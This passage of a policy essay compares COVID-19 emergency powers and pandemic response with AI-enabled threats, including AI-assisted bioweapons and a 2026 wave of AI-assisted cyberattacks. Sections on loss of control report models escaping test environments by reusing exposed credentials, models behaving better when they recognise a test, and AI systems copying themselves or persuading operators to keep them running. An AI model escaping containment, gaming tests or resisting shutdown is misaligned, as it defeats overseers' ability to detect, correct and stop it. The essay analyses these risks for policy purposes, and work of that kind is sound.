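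Puerto Rico's experience shows the risks of prolonged rule by decree. According to *Emergency powers, anti‐corruption, and policy failures during the COVID‐19 pandemic*, one governor extended or modified the state of emergency 22 times between March and December 2020 and issued 48 executive orders on the pandemic. Her successor then issued orders that contradicted hers and sometimes his own. According to the study, this confused the public and created opportunities for corruption. Legislators might have been just as inconsistent, but they would have had to debate the changes in public.

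A legislature's approval may also make people more willing to comply, especially supporters of the party that opposes the governor. This is plausible because Americans' trust in health agencies is closely correlated with their party, but nobody has tested it well.

### The case against limits

Opponents of these limits worry mainly about speed. After the Wisconsin ruling, Evers said that agreeing on new rules could take weeks, by which time it may be too late (ABA Journal's *Wisconsin Supreme Court strikes down state stay-at-home order issued by health official*). Many state legislatures also meet for only a few months a year. The Temple researchers warn that the new laws threaten states' capacity to respond, and that another outbreak may need quick decisions officials can no longer make.

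This objection is much stronger against some laws than others. Almost all stay-at-home orders in spring 2020 began within a governor's first month of emergency powers, so a 30-day limit wouldn't have delayed them. Legislators would also probably agree to an extension more readily than they did for COVID-19 if an outbreak killed one in ten of the people it infected. A ban on mandates is more dangerous in such an outbreak, because the legislature has to repeal it before officials can impose one. Legislators wrote these bans with a particular disease and vaccine in mind, but Healthbeat's *Idaho's Medical Freedom Act disarms public health* (2025) points out that Idaho's ban reaches far beyond COVID-19 vaccines, and contrasts it with accepted practices that *Jacobson* supports, such as isolating people with tuberculosis.

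### Evidence on actual effects

The measured effects of curbing emergency powers have so far been small. In a 2020 working paper, *Did the Wisconsin Supreme Court Restart a COVID-19 Epidemic?*, Dhaval Dave and colleagues compared Wisconsin with a weighted average of other states. They found no detectable change in social distancing, cases or deaths in the two weeks after the court struck down the state's stay-at-home order. Two weeks is too short to see much effect on deaths, but distancing would have changed at once if the order had been keeping people at home. The result fits mobile phone evidence that most people had been staying at home voluntarily.

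Kentucky tested its time limit in the middle of the Delta wave. On 21 August 2021 the state's highest court sided with the legislature over its new limits, and 17 days later the governor called legislators into a special session. They took three days to extend some emergency measures and end the statewide mask requirement in schools. Most school districts kept masks anyway. The legislature acted fairly quickly, but it needed a governor willing to call it into session. An outbreak that doubled every three days would have grown about 50-fold in those 17 days if nothing had slowed it.

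*Projected Health Outcomes Associated With 3 US Supreme Court Decisions in 2022* projected that the ruling against OSHA's workplace vaccination rule would lead to about 1,400 additional COVID-19 deaths in early 2022. That is a small share of the deaths in the Omicron wave, and the estimate depends on how many workers would have got vaccinated because of the rule.

All of this evidence comes from a disease people already knew about, and most of it from a time when vaccines were available. The laws passed since 2021 haven't been tested in a new pandemic, so their effect on one is unknown.

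### A model act and three foreign examples

In 2023, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states, approved the Model Public-Health Emergency Authority Act as a compromise. It gives governors explicit powers to issue health orders and adds requirements for transparency and accountability. Clearer powers would help defend these orders against legal arguments used in pandemic lawsuits. *Resecuring Public Health Powers* (Gatter) lists such arguments, including unlawful delegation, narrow readings of the word "necessary", and the claim that orders for the whole population are really rules. *Governors Slightly More Bound?* (Diller, 2024) calls the act a disappointment because it restrains governors too little, and legislatures that have just taken powers away from their governors may well agree.

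Germany reached a similar compromise during the pandemic. In November 2020 its parliament listed the measures that state governments could impose, required them to give reasons, and made most orders expire after four weeks unless renewed. These limits avoided the problem with Michigan's 1945 law without making officials wait for a vote on each renewal. *Proportionality, Evidence and the COVID-19-Jurisprudence in Germany* finds that German courts largely confirmed the government's strategy, while parliament repeatedly revised the law behind it.

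Spain's Constitutional Court ruled against its government, but too late to change the response. In July 2021 it decided by six votes to five that the lockdown of spring 2020 had suspended freedom of movement rather than limited it. The government should therefore have declared a "state of exception", which requires parliament's approval in advance, instead of a "state of alarm". A state of exception can last at most 60 days, but the state of alarm had lasted 98. The authorities also had to cancel or refund fines for breaking the lockdown. In October 2021 the court also ruled against the six-month extension of a later state of alarm, because parliament had given up its regular control over the measures.

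South Korea expanded its powers after MERS. Amendments in 2015 let health officials obtain patients' phone location and card payment records without a warrant, and required them to publish where patients had been. The amendments made contact tracing very fast in 2020, but the published details sometimes allowed neighbours to identify a patient. Officials published fewer details after the national human rights commission objected.

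### A new pathogen in a state with strict limits

Suppose a new respiratory virus reaches a state that limits emergency orders to 30 days, as Kentucky does, and bans medical mandates, as Idaho does, but has kept its ordinary laws on isolating sick people.

| Measure | Who can order it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Closing businesses and limiting gatherings | Governor | 30 days, then only with the legislature's approval |
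| Isolating infected people | State or local health officials | Until they are no longer infectious |
| Quarantining travellers from abroad | CDC, if a presidential order covers the disease | Until the risk of infection has passed |
| Vaccination of hospital staff | Hospitals with Medicare or Medicaid money, or the federal health department | No fixed limit |
| Masks, tests or vaccination for the general public | Nobody in the state | – |

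Someone could challenge even the first row by arguing that staying at home is an "action taken to prevent" a disease, so an order requiring it is a banned mandate. The governor's lawyers would reply that closing a bar doesn't require anyone to use a medical intervention. A stay-at-home order would be harder to defend than closures.

If 100 people have the virus when the governor acts, and the closures halve the number of infections every two weeks, about 23 people have it after 30 days. If the orders then lapse, and infections double every six days during the two weeks the legislature takes to meet and vote, the number rises to about 114, erasing the first month's gains. The governor can avoid this by calling legislators in during the first week, while the danger is new and the orders are still in force.

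The ban on mandates is harder to plan around, because officials can hand out free tests, masks and vaccines but can't make anyone use them. Under a law like Idaho's, a nursing home that receives Medicaid money could require its nurses to take a test before work, but apparently couldn't require visitors to take one.

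## Which parts of the record apply to AI-enabled threats

In mid-2020, AI safety researchers began debating what COVID-19 implied for AI, starting with *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), by Victoria Krakovna. Many people in the field had hoped that AI would be safer if it developed gradually. In a "slow takeoff", world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year, so governments can learn from less advanced systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a serious problem before very powerful systems exist.

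Krakovna argued that governments had the same three advantages with COVID-19 and that most wasted them. The lessons of SARS did not carry over to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, but most didn't use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

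### How the objections have held up

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that AI would leave more time. Most institutions had acted on COVID-19 within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if the important decisions took years. The pandemic only partly supports this, because governments had also had years to prepare before 2020. The UK, for example, had not fully addressed most of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. South Korea used its time much better, but only after it had been alarmed by MERS. Shah himself noted that AI might never produce the kind of crisis that forces quick decisions.

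He also expected AI to bring fewer new problems than COVID-19, which had surprised governments with problems such as worldwide shortages. Researchers could study why weak AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and he thought the causes would be much the same in stronger ones. He soon conceded that governments had also failed at problems they knew about, and the later inquiries confirm this. His claim about AI looks weaker than it did in 2020. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, a problem researchers could hardly have studied in systems too weak to do so.

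Shah then argued that people can prevent a dangerous AI system from being built, whereas nobody can rule out new diseases. Krakovna answered that safer laboratories and less contact with wild animals make pandemics less likely too. On either view, COVID-19 is mainly a test of what happens once prevention has failed.

Shah also mentioned an argument he didn't accept, that people should expect to soften an AI disaster because the COVID-19 response had cut deaths to a fraction of what they could have been. On the illustrative baselines used earlier, the response averted between a quarter and a little over half of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred by the end of 2021. That is good evidence that societies rarely fail completely, but it is little reassurance about a threat that could do most of its damage in the first few months, when the response to COVID-19 was at its worst.

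Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one, because the virus appeared suddenly, while in a slow takeoff everyone would see AI doing a lot of economically important work long before it became dangerous. Other commenters pointed out that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had given plenty of warning. Krakovna then compared the response from January 2020 onwards to a takeoff lasting months, and the lack of preparation before 2020 to a slow takeoff. This distinction is useful because it separates governments that acted too slowly from those that had time and paid no attention. Barnett's objection applies only to the governments that acted too slowly.

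In a later comment on her own post, Krakovna said she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, although Canada and the UK banned travel when Omicron was already spreading locally. Institutions may therefore get better with practice, at least against threats similar to those they have already faced. They can also give up what they have learned, as happened when the mRNA projects were cancelled.

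Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, made the most accurate forecast in the debate. He predicted that AI risk would become politicised and that a dangerous AI system would easily find human allies to obstruct the response. Public health did become politicised. For example, Democrats' trust in the CDC collapsed under its new leadership. The pandemic can't test his prediction about allies, because a virus can't offer people anything in exchange for their help.

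### Three threats compared

"AI-enabled threats" covers dangers that have little in common. The table compares COVID-19 with three of them. Its last column rests mostly on judgement, because nobody has seen a large-scale event of that kind.

| | COVID-19 | Pathogen made with AI help | Wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks | AI systems acting outside human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of growth | Infections doubled about every three days at first | Depends on the pathogen | Breaches up 30–100% in a year, but one break-in can take 90 minutes | Unknown; software copies quickly but needs computers to run on |
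| Ease of detection | Hard until patients reached hospital | As hard, or harder | Fairly easy so far, because the attacks are noisy | Hard if a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test |
| Time to make and deploy a countermeasure | 500 days from genome to half of US adults vaccinated | Similar, or years for an unfamiliar kind of virus | About two weeks to write a patch, often much longer to install it everywhere | No established countermeasure beyond shutting the system down |
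| Does it adapt on purpose? | No | The pathogen doesn't, but its maker can | Yes | Possibly |
| Can the damage be undone? | Not the deaths | Not the deaths | Mostly, except for stolen data | Only while people can still correct or stop the system |
| Who has authority? | Health agencies, governments and courts | The same, plus police and security services | Mainly the owner of each computer system | Mainly the developer and whoever runs the computers |

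### How much AI helps with making a pathogen

Bengio and colleagues explain that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. That is a much weaker finding than showing that they would.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from early 2026, describes two contrasting results. In a test of practical virology troubleshooting by the nonprofit SecureBio, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the expert virologists. Another nonprofit, Active Site, had 153 novices attempt five laboratory tasks, some with a mid-2025 AI model and the others with only the internet. The model made no significant difference, and 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks. But the trial was too small to settle the question. If the groups were about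 equal in size, only four or five people in each succeeded, so a doubling of the success rate could easily have gone unnoticed. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025.

Current models seem to help trained people more than novices, and most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about trained people. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, nobody can tell whether attacks have been rare because people lacked the knowledge, the materials or the wish to carry them out. AI would make a large difference only if they lacked the knowledge.

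If such a pathogen did spread, most of the COVID-19 record would apply directly, because officials would need the same hospitals, tests, trials and vaccines. The main difference is that an attacker could choose when and where the outbreak starts, and might be able to make another pathogen. The United States would also have fewer staff to respond to the next outbreak. According to Transformer, the government laid off nearly a quarter of the health department in 2025.

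### The cyberattacks of 2026

Cybersecurity is a current test of the adaptation buffer, the time between when people know an AI capability is coming and when it becomes widely available. In early April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and withheld it from the public. Anthropic hoped this programme, Project Glasswing, would let defenders repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That month the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months rather than years.

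Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers ran automated hacking software meant for security testing with cheap open models, or with better models they reached through illegally resold access. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and gave only rudimentary instructions, and the AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

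None of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC judged that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It is encouraging that the defences already exist, but they weren't used. Hong Kong had a similar failure with vaccines. It had enough for its oldest residents long before Omicron arrived, but most of them hadn't taken it. The NCSC's judgement may also be too favourable, because the agency knows only about attacks that somebody noticed. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also reports the agency's warning that the attacks are easy to detect now but might not stay so if developers of these tools start to prioritise stealth.

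Restricting Mythos Preview could not have stopped this wave, because the attackers relied on older and cheaper models. The restriction gave defenders time to prepare for more capable attacks, most of which may still be to come. On 1 December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

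Officials may have been slow to see the rise in cyberattacks. According to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026), experts had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the large number of newly discovered flaws when the NCSC launched its annual report on 3 November. Three weeks later, the agency said the rise had begun in September. The two statements may refer to different measures, but if they describe the same trend, officials took about two months to recognise it, even though individual attacks were easy to spot.

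The slower growth makes that delay less harmful than it would be with a virus. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, describes a Reuters survey in which 16 security firms reported increases in breaches of 30% to 100% since the previous year. If attacks double every year, a two-week delay means about 3% more of them, whereas infections that double every three days grow about 25-fold in that time. The annual figure could hide a much steeper rise since September. The increase already exceeded the capacity of some firms, which turned victims away much as hospitals did in 2020.

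The attacks also show why broad defences stay effective longer than narrow ones, as they did against new COVID-19 variants. Threat analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malicious software for each target, which defeats defenders who look for known tools. Requiring a second proof of identity at login still works, whatever software the attacker uses.

### Models that reached real systems

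*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems during security tests in summer 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Anthropic's *Security*, an index of the company's announcements, lists an investigation of three cases in which a Claude model got onto the internet this way. A security test asks a model to break into something, so these incidents are clearer evidence of weak containment than of systems with goals of their own. They are still the kind of early, small warning that Krakovna had in mind.

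COVID-19 is a poorer guide to loss of control of an AI system than to any other AI-enabled threat. Tests for the virus became cheaper and more plentiful over time, and examining an infected sample did not change it. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so testing can become less reliable as systems become more capable. Every later step of the response depends on detection, and researchers have nothing like a vaccine for this threat. Developers can shut down a system they still control. If a system could copy itself to other people's computers, or persuade its operators to leave it running, the developers would have to find every copy or win over everyone helping it.

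### Which delays AI can shorten

AI helps defenders as well, most of all when they are repairing their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla, using the company's Mythos Preview model, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older model had found in an earlier version. In three weeks, businesses using another Anthropic model patched over 2,100 flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports the company's own total.

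Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which many companies rely on and volunteers often maintain. By late November Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629 of the flaws, or about one in eight. Finding flaws is now easier than checking that each one is real, writing a patch that breaks nothing else, and getting users to install it. Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

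Many of the reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic puts its accuracy across all projects at 94%, so curl may be unusual, or the company may be using a lenient standard. Better models should reduce the number of false reports.

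So far, one flaw in eight has been patched, which is lower than the 18% vaccination coverage among Hong Kong's oldest residents when Omicron arrived. The comparison is rough, because a flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it, whereas the virus reached unvaccinated people through ordinary contact. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 published flaws to Anthropic and reports known attacks on only two. Unpatched flaws become more dangerous as more people gain access to models of similar ability.

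Rushing repairs is also risky. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that rushed patches probably caused some major outages that month. The CDC made a similar mistake when it shipped its COVID-19 test kits before it had finished checking them.

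Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that a shortage of staff only partly explains the difference between attack and defence. An attacker's AI agent gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and a failed attempt has almost no consequences. A defender's agent works on live systems, where a mistake can cause the outage the agent is meant to prevent, and often nobody can be certain that a defensive measure has worked. A person therefore has to approve each action and answer for it. Chismon cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. He expects this difference to favour attackers in the short term, though his agency is building an AI system to find and fix weaknesses in government networks.

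Vaccines have a similar bottleneck. Designing Moderna's vaccine took two of the 500 days between the publication of the virus's genome and the vaccination of half of American adults. If AI had made the design instant and halved the 63 days before the first volunteer got a dose, the total would have fallen by about 7%. Researchers would still have had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus, and clinics would still have had to give the doses.

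That calculation understates what AI could do against a less familiar virus, because Moderna had years of research into SARS and MERS to draw on. Transformer notes that working out one protein's structure used to take months or years, and that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. For a virus from a little-studied family, AI might replace years of groundwork, saving far more than two days.

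AI could also have helped with detection in Wuhan by connecting the genome that one company had sequenced with the cluster of patients at a hospital. It would have helped less over the following three weeks, when Chinese officials held information back for reasons that better analysis wouldn't have changed. AI would also do less about governors who disagree about ventilators, legislators who ban mandates, and people who don't trust the agency offering them a vaccine.

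### How much one pandemic can prove

Although COVID-19 is a single case, it is enough to show that a wealthy country with a top score for preparedness can fail to make good use of a month's warning, and that people can produce an effective vaccine against a new virus within a year.

The COVID-19 record is weak evidence of how often something happens. Suppose someone thinks two hypotheses are equally likely, that governments waste the first month of a new threat 80% of the time and that they waste it 40% of the time. Seeing governments waste it once should raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. Nearly 200 governments faced the virus, but they don't count as 200 separate tests, because they had the same warnings from the WHO and copied each other's decisions.

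Comparisons between those governments are more informative. New Zealand and Hong Kong had about the same time to vaccinate older people and got very different results. This difference is good evidence that preparation matters. But both faced the same virus, so the comparison can't show what would happen with a threat that grows faster or tries to avoid detection. The outbreaks and cyberattacks of 2026 help a little because they are different threats.

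### Sorting the lessons

The lessons that apply to all three AI-enabled threats are about people and organisations. Discovering a problem, or even inventing the remedy, can take far less time than getting the remedy to everyone who needs it. Spare capacity, whether test factories or security teams, shrinks between emergencies unless someone pays to keep it. A body responsible for a defence shouldn't be the only judge of whether it works, as the FDA learned from the CDC. Time gained by delaying a threat is wasted if nobody uses it to prepare. Trust can collapse along party lines within a year, which matters for any response that depends on voluntary cooperation.

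Other lessons apply only to biological threats, including a pathogen made with AI help, and not to hacking or uncontrolled AI. They concern the reproduction number, the share of people who need a vaccine to end an outbreak, and the way an epidemic slows as survivors become immune. Closing a border kept the virus out of New Zealand, but it does nothing against an attack that arrives over the internet. Stay-at-home orders also have no close equivalent, because an organisation that disconnects its computers loses the services it was trying to protect.

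Some of the reassuring parts of the record don't transfer to any of the three. The COVID-19 virus mutated by chance, whereas a person using AI to attack could plan, wait until hospitals were full, and study the government's response to work around it. An AI system acting on its own might do the same. Global life expectancy was almost back to normal by 2023, but that recovery depended on hospitals, laboratories and governments that the virus had not destroyed, and an attacker could target those first.

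## Adaptation and prevention compared

A society that loses its hospitals and laboratories in an attack may have little chance to adapt at all. This worry is part of a general argument against the resilience-first strategy:

1. A new catastrophic threat can do most of its damage before a society finishes detecting it, deciding what to do, and producing and deploying a countermeasure.
2. COVID-19 showed that even rich societies go through these steps slowly.
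3. Some of the harms that AI could make possible would be impossible to recover from.
4. Therefore adaptation can't be the main defence against catastrophic AI risks.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a defence that sometimes arrives too late can still be the best one available. The argument also depends on prevention doing better, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would.

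### How well the premises hold

A contagious pathogen can spread faster than a society responds. The first waves of COVID-19 in Lombardy, London and New York peaked before a vaccine could have arrived, even one made in 100 days. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an engineered pathogen could be worse, because developing a cure takes longer than releasing a new threat, which replicates in the meantime. The paper sees a similar problem in power grids and water systems, where software can go unrepaired for years or decades because the equipment can't stop running, the supplier has gone out of business, or other systems depend on the old version. It accepts that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

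Most of the damage from COVID-19 came after a countermeasure existed. Excess deaths peaked in 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines. By then the slow steps were manufacturing and delivery, which preparation could have shortened. Distancing and border closures had also begun within weeks of the outbreak. A more lethal virus might leave less time for such measures, or it might frighten people into acting sooner.

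The claim that rich societies respond slowly also needs qualifying. Half of American adults were fully vaccinated 500 days after the virus's genome was published. That was slow compared with the spread of the virus, but no earlier vaccine had been developed so quickly. Speed also varied widely between countries, and South Korea, for example, began testing early. The delays of 2020 are good evidence of how unprepared societies behave, but they don't show the fastest a society can respond.

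The claim about permanent harm has to rest on conjecture and on evidence from outside COVID-19, because the pandemic can't show whether people could recover from something much worse. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Black Death, which killed around half of Europe's population, and to mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms with reversed molecular structures that immune defences might not recognise. Bernardi and colleagues favour adaptation but also warn that some damage could become permanent if it goes unchecked even briefly, as when sudden mass unemployment destabilises a society before it can adjust.

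In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of bioweapons real. They consider catastrophe from AI systems acting against their developers' intentions a speculative risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. One weakness of the comparison is that astronomers had seven years to take measurements before any impact, while researchers may not find out that an AI system is dangerous until it has done harm.

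Narayanan and Kapoor also object to multiplying the size of a possible catastrophe by its probability, because nobody has good data for either number. That is a fair criticism of precise estimates, but a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on it. The possibility of permanent harm is a reason not to depend on adaptation alone.

### Resilience that nobody had funded

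Supporters of resilience can reply that COVID-19 tested a neglected version of it. The American stockpile held only a tiny fraction of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require, and the CDC laboratory that designed the national test had hardly any staff. Governments that had invested after an earlier outbreak, as in South Korea and Uganda, responded much faster.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks adaptation can't work, but a weaker reason to rely on it, because governments tend to neglect defences whose benefits nobody sees in a normal year. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this in their 2026 reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that resilience needs only ordinary policymaking, but that the United States has become bad at it after decades of adding procedures and ways to block decisions. They had yet to see concrete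 federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor and colleagues propose repairing ordinary policymaking through serious institutional reform, which would also help with later technologies. They use clinical trials as an example. They want researchers to ask how trials could be faster, whereas people often stop at the observation that trials will hold back drugs designed with AI. The vaccine timetable supports them, since human trials and authorisation took 277 of the 500 days.

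Institutions usually change slowly, however, and some American changes since the pandemic have weakened resilience, including the cancelled mRNA projects and the state bans on mandates. A society can also become more vulnerable while its government debates reform. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky 2026), warns that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. If resilience takes ten years to build and a dangerous capability arrives in two, much of that resilience will come too late, even if building it was the best long-run strategy.

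Weak government is a problem for prevention too. Officials who can't keep a mask stockpile full may also struggle to track every advanced computer chip.

### Prevention's own record

Prevention also failed in 2019 and 2020. The virus reached people, and almost every country failed to keep it out. Nobody knows which kind of prevention failed to stop the first infections, because the virus's origin is still unresolved.

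The main international investigation is SAGO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). SAGO, a group of 27 experts that advises the WHO, worked for nearly three and a half years. Most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, according to an article by 23 of the group's original members, excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*. But the group could not rule out a laboratory-related accident, as CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports. WHO (2025) adds that the group never received much of the information it needed to evaluate every hypothesis fully.

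The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19, with far more certainty than SAGO's evidence allows. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls a leak "plausible, though unproven", which is closer to SAGO's view.

Whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory accident matters for prevention. An animal origin would strengthen the case for regulating the wildlife trade and monitoring live-animal markets, while a laboratory accident would strengthen the case for stricter safety rules and closer oversight of risky experiments. Aviation regulators correct the particular fault that caused a crash, but nobody can do the same for the pandemic without knowing what went wrong.

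Governments don't need to know how the pandemic began before making laboratories safer, because proof that the virus came from an animal wouldn't make a future laboratory accident less likely. If there is only a 20% chance that a laboratory accident caused the pandemic, laboratory research still accounts, in expectation, for about 4.4 million of the 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023. Safety rules that made such accidents even slightly less likely would be very valuable.

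The historical record probably makes prevention look worse than it is, because prevented outbreaks can't be counted. This also makes prevention hard to fund. *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (Fletcher, 2026) argues that One Health, an approach that treats human, animal and environmental health together, still lacks a proper budget. In February, the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects. That is about a ninth of the extra $4.5 billion a year that an international commission proposed in 2016 for pandemic preparedness.

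Prevention and resilience were both neglected before COVID-19, so the pandemic can't show which would do better with enough money. But a single failure of prevention can kill millions of people, so any strategy needs a plan for what to do if prevention fails.

### The dispute over extraordinary measures

For AI, prevention would largely mean restricting who can build or use the most capable models. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls *AI as Normal Technology* one of the wisest things he has read about AI, then asks what would follow if it is wrong. He describes the opposing view that AI, unlike cars and electricity, could soon begin to improve itself. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he concludes that AI is abnormal and implies support for "extraordinary" rules to keep companies from selling overly dangerous products, without saying what the rules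 would be.

Kapoor and Narayanan therefore define "extraordinary" themselves. A measure is more extraordinary if it acts on harms not yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. A rule that let officials decide by executive order which AI models companies may release could have all three.

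The stay-at-home orders of 2020 had at least two of these features, since they used emergency powers to confine millions of healthy people. Taiwan, which acted early, needed no lockdown in the first two years. The contrast supports Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that governments that don't invest in resilience will end up taking harsher measures. But it also means that adaptation isn't always gentler than prevention, since a late response to an outbreak can restrict far more people than a rule that applies to a few AI companies.

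They also worry that restrictions on AI would keep growing. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. These are fair examples of overreaction, although neither technology could have helped one person start a pandemic.

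### Why restrictions on AI wear off

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains why it is hard to keep a dangerous capability scarce. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so governments can monitor the few companies that make them. But the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox, and the cost of reaching that level falls quickly. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

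Bernardi and colleagues note that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. At this rate of decline, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about control. They compare advanced chips to enriched uranium, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. They propose tracking the chips, protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and building safeguards into models. They aim mainly to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, and don't expect to keep AI from rival superpowers. They also suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

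Safeguards catch some misuse. Tabarrok describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic gave details of five cases where researchers had used its models for work that might help someone develop a biological weapon. Some had bypassed access controls and concealed sensitive parts of their work. Nobody knows how many other cases went unnoticed, and a developer can't monitor people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

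Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, but a government can lift a restriction next year if the danger turns out to be small. This is a strong argument for at least a temporary restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that researchers and defenders lose a useful tool while the restriction lasts.

In practice, most of these writers accept some delay. Toner supports keeping new capabilities private for months or years, and she finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want little more than that. Kapoor and Narayanan think testing models before release could give defenders more time. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages for the same reason, and present adaptation as a complement to restrictions. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and want to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists indefinitely.

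### What an adaptation buffer is worth

Instead of indefinite nonproliferation, Toner proposes making the most of the adaptation buffer before a capability becomes widely available. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying release or recognising a dangerous capability sooner. For example, AI companies run trials to measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a bioweapon. Toner interpreted the results to mean that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote.

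An illustrative model shows how much a buffer can help. Let *D* be the time a society needs to put protection in place, and *B* the length of the buffer. If the work begins as soon as people see the capability coming, then the period in which attackers have the capability and the public has no protection is

*X* = max(0, *D* − *B*)

COVID-19 provides two values for *D*. The US authorised Moderna's vaccine 11.2 months after the genome was published, and half of American adults had completed a course of any vaccine 16.4 months after publication. The last column of the table uses 5.9 months, on the assumption that preparation cuts the time to authorisation to 100 days and halves the 158 days between authorisation and that level of coverage.

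| Buffer | Exposure until authorisation | Exposure until half of adults have a full course | The same, with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 months | 16.4 months | 5.9 months |
| 3 months | 8.2 months | 13.4 months | 2.9 months |
| 12 months | 0 | 4.4 months | 0 |
| 24 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, shortening the response time by a month reduces exposure as much as adding a month to the buffer. With a three-month buffer, preparation reduces exposure by about ten and a half months, slightly more than another nine months of restrictions would. If there is a 2% chance of an attack in each month of exposure, preparation lowers the total chance from about 24% to 6%.

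Poorer countries would need much more time. Only 3.6% of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated 23 months after the virus's genome was published, so even a 24-month buffer would have left nearly everyone there exposed.

The model also underestimates the risk from new pathogens, because it assumes that defenders can finish their work before an attack. They can do this for a software flaw that they find first, but they can't design or test a vaccine for a new virus until the outbreak begins. A society can use the buffer only to prepare, for example by building factories and planning trials. Even a 24-month buffer would leave the full 5.9 months of exposure. That is about three times as long as an unchecked virus would take to infect a country of 67 million people (58 days, if it starts with 100 infections and doubles every three days).

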